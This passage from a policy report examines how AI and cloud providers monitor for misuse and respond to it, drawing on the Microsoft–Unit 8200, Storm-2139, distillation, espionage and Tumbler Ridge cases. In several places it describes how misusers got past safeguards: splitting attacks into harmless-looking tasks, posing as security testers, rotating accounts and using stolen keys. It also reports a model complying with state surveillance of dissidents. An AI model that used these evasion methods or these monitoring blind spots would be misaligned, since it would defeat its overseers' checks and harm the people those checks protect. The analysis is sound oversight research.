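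A transfer of that size should be one of the easiest things for a provider to notice, because cloud companies meter the data that leaves their data centers. In its final statement, however, Microsoft cites only "public reporting" for the ministry's apparent plan to transfer the data to a competitor. A provider that opens an investigation could set an alert for large transfers from the account. It would have to decide in advance whether it had the right to stop one, since the data belongs to the customer.

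The transfer is also part of a legal dispute. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Microsoft because its European headquarters are in Ireland. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint cites allegations by Microsoft employees that the company helped remove evidence of the surveillance from data centres in the EU. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) reports that the council also sent the regulator internal Microsoft files, and that Microsoft disputes the council's claims about how effective the company's inquiries were. AFP's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports that the commission confirmed it was assessing the complaint. A regulator with legal powers may be able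 to establish what the transferred data contained, which Microsoft had chosen not to examine.

The cut-off also left the Israeli military with hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of those, according to an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek. Microsoft could watch the other subscriptions for sudden growth in storage, but a customer that spread the files across many accounts would be harder to spot.

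### What Microsoft changed in June 2026

Microsoft published its final statement in June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and the company repeated that neither it nor its advisers had accessed the ministry's content at any time. It also announced five changes, partly in response to Covington's suggestions:

- It is revising the human rights checks that it makes before it signs contracts for national-security work.
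- It is reviewing how it oversees employees who hold security clearances outside the United States.
- It will periodically reconsider how its policies apply as projects grow or circumstances change, for instance when a war begins.
- It will give employees more guidance on forbidden uses and on when to refer a question to someone more senior.
- It has added a channel through which employees can report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish.

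The review of clearances may matter more than it seems, because an engineer with a foreign security clearance may know what a client is doing while that country's law forbids telling colleagues at headquarters. However good the company's usage records were, the people with the authority to act on the engineer's knowledge would not have it.

The third change addresses the clearest failure in this case. Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200 began two years before the war in Gaza, so a check at the start could not have covered what the unit did later. Microsoft also says it will re-examine what triggers additional checks. A sharp rise in an intelligence agency's storage would be an obvious trigger, and Microsoft could detect it without opening a file, but the five changes do not mention usage records.

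## How well can a model provider detect misuse?

Microsoft had to use bills, emails and newspaper reports to work out what Unit 8200 was storing. A company that runs its own AI model has better evidence, because every prompt and answer passes through its machines. But it may handle millions of conversations a day, and a request that helps a criminal often looks exactly like one that helps an honest programmer. The published cases suggest that model providers catch some large and serious abuses, often after the harm has begun, and that they do much worse when users reach the model through another company.

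### A proposal from before ChatGPT

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) made an early proposal for this kind of monitoring in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*. At the time, AI suppliers mostly sold narrow services such as translation and face recognition, and generally let customers sign up online and then left them alone. Javadi and colleagues proposed that suppliers start with their billing records and also analyse the images customers sent and the answers they got back.

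The paper suggests checking these records for "misuse indicators". For a face-recognition service, these include:

- a very high rate of requests, or a very large number of different faces, which may mean that the customer is watching a whole population
- repeated attempts to find the same person in images from different places, which may mean that the customer is tracking somebody
- objects such as protest placards in the images, which may mean that the customer is screening demonstrators.

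To catch unforeseen misuse, the supplier would compare each customer's current behaviour with their past behaviour and with that of other customers. It might also have to examine activity across accounts, because some attacks on a model require coordinating several accounts.

Javadi and colleagues did not build or test the system, and they warned that an alarm would usually indicate possible misuse rather than prove it. But model providers now use most of these ideas. The tracking indicator also fits the police analyst in the invented case, who spent weeks asking about the same three journalists. But her questions would be harder to count than face searches because she could word them in many ways.

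### From an automatic check to an investigator

Model providers now combine several methods, and each has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | One prompt, answer or conversation | Harmful work split into harmless-looking pieces |
| Account signals | One account's behaviour over time | A misuser who keeps changing accounts |
| Grouping of linked accounts | Payments, internet addresses and timing across accounts | Accounts with no visible connection |
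| Summaries without personal details | Themes across many conversations | A lone misuser |
| Human review | Flagged accounts and public evidence | Whatever nobody has flagged |

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores text for a particular kind of harm. It can check a prompt before the main model answers, and the answer as the model writes it. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of classifiers it had trained to block help with dangerous weapons. Of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company described a cheaper version, which runs a quick check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These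 results are good, but they cover a narrow subject with fairly recognisable content, and they do not show how well a classifier would recognise unlawful surveillance.

Account signals add context that a single conversation lacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarized each account's activity and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model had helped, and the actual or potential damage. They added these components instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score.

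Summaries can also cover many users at once without identifying any of them, as in Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024. A model describes each conversation without names or other private details, and the system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few people. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. But because it discards small groups, it could easily overlook misuse by one police analyst.

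Human investigators can compare what they find in an account with evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked from China and disguised their location. The investigators found text from the accounts in posts on the social network X. Users in one group had uploaded their own work reports, and OpenAI concluded that they were probably the social-media team of a private company working for Chinese provincial governments. Users in the other group wrote like people connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links other accounts to known hacking groups, partly because somebody had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register one of the accounts.

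Prompts can therefore reveal a client that a sign-up check would have missed, but usually only if the user is careless.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms can outnumber real ones by even more here than in the search for hidden training, because harmful conversations may be far rarer. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

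- Real alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- False alarms: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

About one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the alarms would take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people. Halving the false-alarm rate would still leave 50,000 innocent conversations to check.

A second stage can greatly reduce the number of false alarms that reviewers see. The provider could have a slower, more capable model reread each flagged conversation, along with the account's recent history, before any person sees it. Suppose this model confirms 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. The reviewers would then have about 1,940 cases, nearly half of them real, and could finish in a little over 300 hours. However, the provider would miss about 60 harmful conversations instead of 10.

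| | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| With a second stage that confirms 1% of false alarms | 940 | 1,000 | 48% |
| With a second stage that confirms 20% of false alarms | 940 | 20,000 | 4% |

The last row shows what happens if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first. This is realistic, because both may misclassify a conversation about testing a company's defences as an attack.

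A provider can also reduce false alarms by counting flags per account. Suppose every account has 20 conversations, and all 1,000 harmful conversations come from 50 accounts. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will catch nearly all 50. If false alarms were random, it would also investigate about six of the five million accounts of honest users. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain accounts, since a security consultant, for example, may trigger the classifier every working day. A misuser can also defeat the rule by spreading the same 1,000 conversations over 1,000 accounts, so the provider needs to know which accounts belong to the same user.

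### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers whose pattern of activity exposed them after their individual requests had not. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. It concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

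The attackers' software split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic's systems eventually detected how sustained the activity was. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, much faster than a person could work. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

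The case supports monitoring accounts as well as individual prompts, but Anthropic detected the campaign too late to prevent every intrusion. Anthropic does not say how long the attackers had been active before it detected them. Speed is also weak evidence of a crime, because a legitimate security firm may run automated tests just as quickly.

A count of suspicious techniques would not have singled out these attackers either. Guru and colleagues gave them the maximum risk score of 100, but found that they had used Claude for 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Several low-risk users had used it for more. According to the researchers, the attackers stood out because their software linked many stages of an attack into one largely automatic operation. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such patterns. The researchers calculated the score of 100 after a full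 investigation, so it doesn't show that an automatic system would have caught the group early.

### 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed a different kind of misuse, unauthorized distillation, that was almost invisible in any single conversation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers to do it to build a rival. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

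| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern, and technical details led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Technical details matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical details pointed to the company, and the timing matched its public product plans |

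Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On average, each account sent fewer than 700 requests, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks. The prompts were also ordinary: in a typical one, the user asked Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A provider that judged each conversation separately would almost certainly have missed the pattern.

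Resellers make distillation campaigns harder to trace. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In such a network, two accounts that share a payment card probably come from the same reseller but may have different users, which a provider can easily miss. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, but some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

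The Alibaba campaign was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined, which suggests that exposing those campaigns did little to deter others. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic says it now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations because the three companies are its competitors. Its February announcement also argued for the export controls that limit their access to chips. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between theft and standard industry practice is blurred. The number of accounts and the payment patterns are evidence of large-scale, coordinated use, but outsiders can't check the technical details that link this use to particular companies.

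### What an integrator hides

When requests arrive through an integrator's product, the provider loses much of the context it needs to judge them. Hundreds of people may share one account, so the provider can't easily tell whether one person asked about a journalist fifty times or fifty people each asked once. Unusual behaviour is also harder to spot, because the account's normal traffic already includes many kinds of work.

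Anthropic describes a group of fake dating apps that used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps showed roughly three invented people for each real one and charged users to keep chatting. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any single conversation. Anthropic would have had to see the apps themselves to understand the fraud.

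Resellers cause similar problems even when the subject is dangerous. One reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One of those customers used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no prompts. A classifier can still block their requests as they arrive, but investigators can't read earlier ones.

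Criminals sometimes steal API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, so that their requests appear to come from that customer. One hacker who targeted European political parties ran his campaign for a month using only stolen keys. Even a careful identity check would not have exposed him, because it would have verified the keys' real owner.

In the police case, even if the contractor used the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would see only one account belonging to a document-search company, with questions from many public bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer a partial remedy by letting business customers attach an anonymous code for each end user to their requests. With these codes, Anthropic could see that one person kept returning to the same three names, and could ask the contractor about that person without first learning who she was. But the contractor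 has to supply the codes, and a dishonest contractor could leave them out or make them up.

### When lawful and unlawful work look the same

A detective investigating a kidnapping might ask the same questions the analyst asked about the journalists. Even a better classifier couldn't distinguish the two cases, because the prompts don't show whether there was a warrant.

Hacking poses the same problem, since defenders and attackers both scan networks and look for flaws. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models block clearly forbidden activity, such as developing ransomware, in real time. The company runs a vetting programme that lets defenders keep using the models for activities that could be either attack or defence.

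Models and classifiers are also less reliable when a user breaks a harmful project into ordinary tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards worked less consistently once he divided the work into smaller sessions. In another case, officials in a Chinese state security bureau used Claude to produce daily reports on dissidents, and it complied across many sessions without intervention. A Russian buyer who planned to route European goods around trade controls gave Claude tasks that each looked mundane, including finding suppliers and drafting requests for quotes.

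The closest real parallel to the police contractor is a case in Mali, where a single subscriber, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. He removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that compiles a file on any phone number. That was a far clearer warning than anything in the police analyst's prompts, and a provider could design a classifier to detect it. But the finished system runs on the customer's own computers with other AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped his development work but did not affect the system itself. A provider that detects such a project late may be able to do little about it.

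### Counting what nobody caught

Nearly all these results come from the companies whose safeguards they describe. OpenAI (2025) says it has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but readers can't tell from that count what proportion of misuse the company catches. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail about those accounts. They found that the share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and acknowledged that better detection may have contributed.

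Companies also choose which cases to publish and how much evidence to include. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign named none of the victims and gave no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could compare with their own records. Its September 2026 report is more useful to outsiders because it lists websites and other traces they can look up for several cases. They can use these traces to confirm that an operation existed, but seldom to confirm what the users asked Claude to do.

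Tips from outsiders provide some evidence of what automatic systems miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that the company's investigation of a Cambodian scam network began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. The companies' own systems might eventually have caught these users, but the cases show the value of sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that the people behind such operations seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models.

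Appeals give a partial view of mistaken bans. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. It therefore reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed and about 0.1% of all bans. The proportions were similar in the first half of that year, when it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025).

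More than one ban in a thousand may have been a mistake, because many people may open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing, and Anthropic judges the appeals itself. The figures also include bans for reasons other than harmful prompts, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. They leave out users who keep their accounts but get refusals or weaker answers because of a false alarm, some of whom may not have known this was happening. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national-security concerns.

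An independent evaluator could measure detection more directly by opening two kinds of test accounts and counting how many of each the provider flags. Some would run realistic but harmless imitations of misuse, and the others would do legitimate work that looks suspicious. The test should include accounts that reach the model through an integrator, because a provider could be very good at detecting misuse by its direct customers and still miss the police analyst.

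## What happens when a supplier finds misuse?

Flagging misuse protects people only if the supplier acts on the flag. The supplier can respond in at least six ways, from a warning email to a call to the police, and its contracts largely let it choose among them. Customers often have the least chance to object to the responses that could hurt them most.

### From a warning to a police report

| Response | Who usually decides | What evidence it usually takes | Can the customer contest it? |
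|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An automatic system or the safety team | Repeated flags | It can reply, but has little to contest |
| Limits on use | An automatic system | One flagged request, or a risk rating | Only if it knows about the limit |
| Suspension or ban | An automatic system or safety staff, and senior managers for a large client | A breach of the rules | Usually, by appealing to the supplier |
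| Civil suit | The supplier's lawyers, then a judge | Evidence that will stand up in court | Yes, though emergency orders may come first |
| Telling other suppliers | The security team | Technical traces and suspected identities | Rarely, because it seldom finds out |
| Report to the authorities | Safety and legal staff, sometimes senior managers | A credible threat, or material the law says to report | Not before the report |

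A warning does little harm to an honest customer and gives it a chance to find whoever is responsible. According to OpenAI's 2025 guidance for developers using its GPT-5 model, the company typically emailed a warning when a developer's account kept triggering its checks for dangerous requests. If the requests continued, usually for another seven days, OpenAI cut off the account's access to the model. When a developer had attached a code for each end user, OpenAI could cut off one person instead of everybody. Without these codes, an integrator such as the contractor in the police case might lose the service for all its clients because of one analyst.

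Limits leave the account open but reduce what the customer can do with it. The supplier may refuse all requests on a subject, slow the account down or pass its requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's promise in June 2026 to tell people about certain rejected or downgraded requests was important because people can't appeal against a limit they haven't noticed.

Anthropic banned more than a million accounts over six months in late 2025, too many for a person to study each one closely. A customer can normally appeal a ban, but only to the company that imposed it. Large clients can expect more care, as the Israeli defence ministry received from Microsoft. The EU's Digital Services Act offers smaller customers some protection. A host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give reasons, and all but the smallest online platforms must also offer a free appeal.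 It is unsettled whether a chatbot or a model API counts as a host or an online platform under the Act.

Reporting the police force would be awkward because it is itself an authority. AWS or Anthropic would have to approach a prosecutor or a data-protection regulator, with little proof to offer. Asking the contractor first would be more sensible.

### Tracing Storm-2139 through the courts

Banning accounts does little to stop people who were never customers. In July 2024, according to the security news site teiss, Microsoft discovered a breach of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. The intruders were using paying customers' API keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access; and users, who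 made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The customers had left their keys exposed online but had not made the images, so suspending them would have punished the victims of the theft.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia in December 2024. US procedure lets a company sue people it can't identify and then use the court's powers to find out who they are, for instance by demanding records from other firms. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) relies on laws against hacking, racketeering, and copyright and trademark violations, as well as Virginia state law.

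Microsoft had grounds to sue in Virginia because the group also used other suppliers there. The group had copied images to an AWS server in the state, and its web addresses ended in .org and .net, which two organisations in Reston manage. A group that abuses one supplier usually depends on several more, and each may have records that help an investigator.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. After the filings became public in January 2025, members speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a relay, or proxy, through which more than 3,500 people used the stolen keys. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld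 their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

The lawsuit was effective for tracing the group. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people and had four names about two months later. It is less clear whether the suit deterred anyone. Microsoft's main evidence is the panic in the group's chat channels, where some members retaliated by publishing the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. A Virginia judgment would also be hard to enforce against somebody in Iran. Microsoft had strong claims because the group had broken into its computers, but a supplier may have little more than a breach of contract claim against a paying customer who merely violates its usage policy.

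According to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), in June 2026 Google sued a Chinese network that had used its Gemini model to create hundreds of fake websites for scams, and worked with the FBI and phone companies such as AT&T and Verizon to shut the network down. This approach is promising because phone companies can block scam messages even if the scammers switch from Gemini to another model.

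### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school before killing herself. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

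O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had flagged the attacker's account for human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After her name became public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning users had missed.

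The ban did nothing to protect anyone the user might hurt. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer monitor an account that had alarmed it, while she was still free to use another.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria for contacting the police "several months" before the letter. The new criteria allow for a dangerous user who never mentions a target, a weapon or a date, and mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The letter does not say whether staff applied the new criteria to accounts they had already banned. Doing so would have taken little effort and might have brought this account back to their attention before February. OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically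 review the thresholds for automatic flags.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. That would be more troubling than a badly chosen threshold, but the allegation is unproven. The province attributes it to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

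If the allegation is true, the reviewers reached the right conclusion and their superiors rejected it, so a better classifier or looser criteria would not have been enough. A company could reduce this risk by letting trained reviewers contact the police themselves and requiring any executive who overrules them to record the reason.

The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Outsiders can't yet judge how clear the warning signs were. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with her government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

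### Should suppliers have a duty to warn?

In the United States, the idea of a duty to warn comes largely from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a patient who told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. California's highest court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient seriously endangers somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with one of several hundred million users. The province can reply that OpenAI had people review this particular user's conversations, which makes the province's claim stronger than one about the general dangers of chatbots.

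The province also has to show that a report would have made a difference. Its complaint asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, notes that the police already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in her home. OpenAI can use this to argue that the police had better information and still did not prevent the attack. But a report of violent conversations might have persuaded them to take the guns away. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the police might also have visited once and closed the file before it happened.

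CIGI's main objection to a legal duty is that companies see only fragments of a person's life and would over-report to protect themselves. This objection is stronger when the threshold for reporting is lower. Suppose a service has 500 million users. If the law required a report on one user in 100,000 each year, police forces around the world would receive 5,000 reports, which they could probably handle. At one in 1,000, they would receive 500,000, almost all about people who would never attack anyone. Banks' reports of suspicious activity already overload investigators in much the same way. A policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that a duty to report would force companies to disclose private conversations on a large scale.

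Law professor Emily Laidlaw told The Canadian Press, in an article published by CKOM, that a legal threshold would probably "not … differ very much" from OpenAI's own. A law could still protect companies that report in good faith, and require companies to keep records of the cases they decide not to report, which a regulator could check.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires a host to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Canada has been slower. In February its justice minister warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not make them quickly, according to Carrier Management (2026). Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for violence and self-harm (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*,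 2026). But B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma complained that it does not require them to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In late September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another.

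### Telling the Commerce Department

Suppliers face more legal difficulty when they suspect misuse that doesn't immediately threaten a life. US law generally bars cloud companies from volunteering customers' files or records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and some other situations. A provider that suspects a customer of secretly training a model for the Chinese army may therefore run a legal risk if it tells the Commerce Department.

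The Cloud Security Act would reduce that risk. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Josh Gottheimer's office, explains that providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2026 with the Republican John Moolenaar, who said it would require companies to verify their users' identity. Moolenaar seems to overstate the bill, since the press release otherwise describes only voluntary reports. The official title, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), also refers only to "exceptions for notifications" to the government about certain foreign entities. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in January if it is still pending.

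The bill would help a provider that wants to report misuse but fears being sued. Reporting would remain optional, so a provider could still stay silent to keep a profitable customer. The bill also wouldn't cover an abuse like the one in the police case, where nobody has ties to a foreign adversary.

### What the laboratories tell one another

Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers:

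- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats to models, including suspected attackers and technical traces of their activity
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, and the Forum says it designed the scheme to comply with antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum's earlier progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

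The agreement seems to leave out many ordinary misusers. Its "threats" are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, so they apparently don't include a person who talks to a chatbot about shooting people or asks it where a journalist has been. Someone OpenAI bans for violent conversations could probably open an account with Anthropic the same day without Anthropic knowing about the ban. The companies could extend the agreement to such people, but they would then be running a private blacklist. The Forum describes no procedure for customers to find out that a member has shared their details, or to correct a mistake.

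The Forum also argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would share less if it did. The argument is plausible, but it also suits the Forum's members.

Several newer schemes mainly concern software flaws and technical threats. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services will share vulnerabilities that AI systems find. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes NVIDIA, plans its own exchange. Neither seems designed to warn one supplier about another's banned customers.

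### Does cutting a customer off stop the misuse?

Many misusers move to other accounts or suppliers. Alibaba shifted its traffic to other Claude accounts when Anthropic banned thousands of them, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings from Microsoft to AWS. Storm-2139 had prepared to switch suppliers. According to Microsoft's complaint, two of the named defendants had versions of the proxy software that worked with several companies' models. teiss reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS and Google.

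A misuser who moves to another large supplier at least faces new checks. Foreign clouds may be less strict or ignore requests from the first supplier's government, but few foreign clouds can provide thousands of advanced chips at short notice. Open-weight models offer the most complete escape, because nobody can cut off a person who runs one on their own hardware.

How much a ban achieves depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average. Its 2024 study, which used different measures, estimated about a year. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. Benchmark comparisons probably understate the gap for long, difficult tasks, and they leave out closed models that developers haven't released. Distillation helps open-weight developers catch up.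 In June 2026 testimony, the Frontier Model Forum named distillation as one reason that advanced models threaten cybersecurity.

Cutting somebody off from the best closed model may therefore delay them by a few months to a year. For hacking, that delay is valuable because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. It is much less useful against a misuser who needs only what last year's models could do. The US government also tried to control access to one of the best closed models in June 2026. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted US organisations on 26 June, and lifted all export controls on the model four days later.

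| Harm | Would an open-weight model do? | What a monitored supplier can still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Yes, on a home computer | Some inconvenience for the misuser |
| Mass scam messages | Yes | Evidence that links accounts and websites |
| Tracking journalists through phone records | Yes, on a few rented chips | A question to the contractor, if somebody complains |
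| Planning an attack in conversation | Yes | A chance to notice and warn the police |
| Hacking that needs the newest abilities | Not for some months | Time for defenders, and records for investigators |
| Expert help with biological weapons | Partly, and increasingly | A delay in access to the best advice |
| Training a leading model | It can help, but the developer still needs a huge cluster | A compute provider that can switch off the machines |

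The last three harms depend most on a monitored supplier. When a user is planning an attack, the supplier helps mainly by warning others, and it loses the chance to do so if it bans the user without telling anyone.

A ban can deter misuse even when free models are available, because many people use whatever is easiest, though a determined expert would get around it. Free image generators already existed when Storm-2139's users broke into Microsoft's service, but they preferred a stolen commercial one. The largest open-weight models also need several expensive chips, so many users rent the hardware or go through a hosting platform, and those suppliers hold their account details.

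The police contractor is careful and skilled. If Anthropic ended its licence, the contractor could switch to an open-weight model on rented chips, perhaps within days. The analyst could then carry on until the contractor or somebody with authority over the police stopped her.

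## What does monitoring cost in privacy?

Most of the records that help a supplier catch misuse describe people who have done nothing wrong. If AWS had kept the police analyst's prompts for 30 days, it would have had evidence against her, but also a second copy of the file she was compiling on three journalists. The journalists had never agreed to AWS's terms and couldn't have known the copy existed.

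### Who learns what

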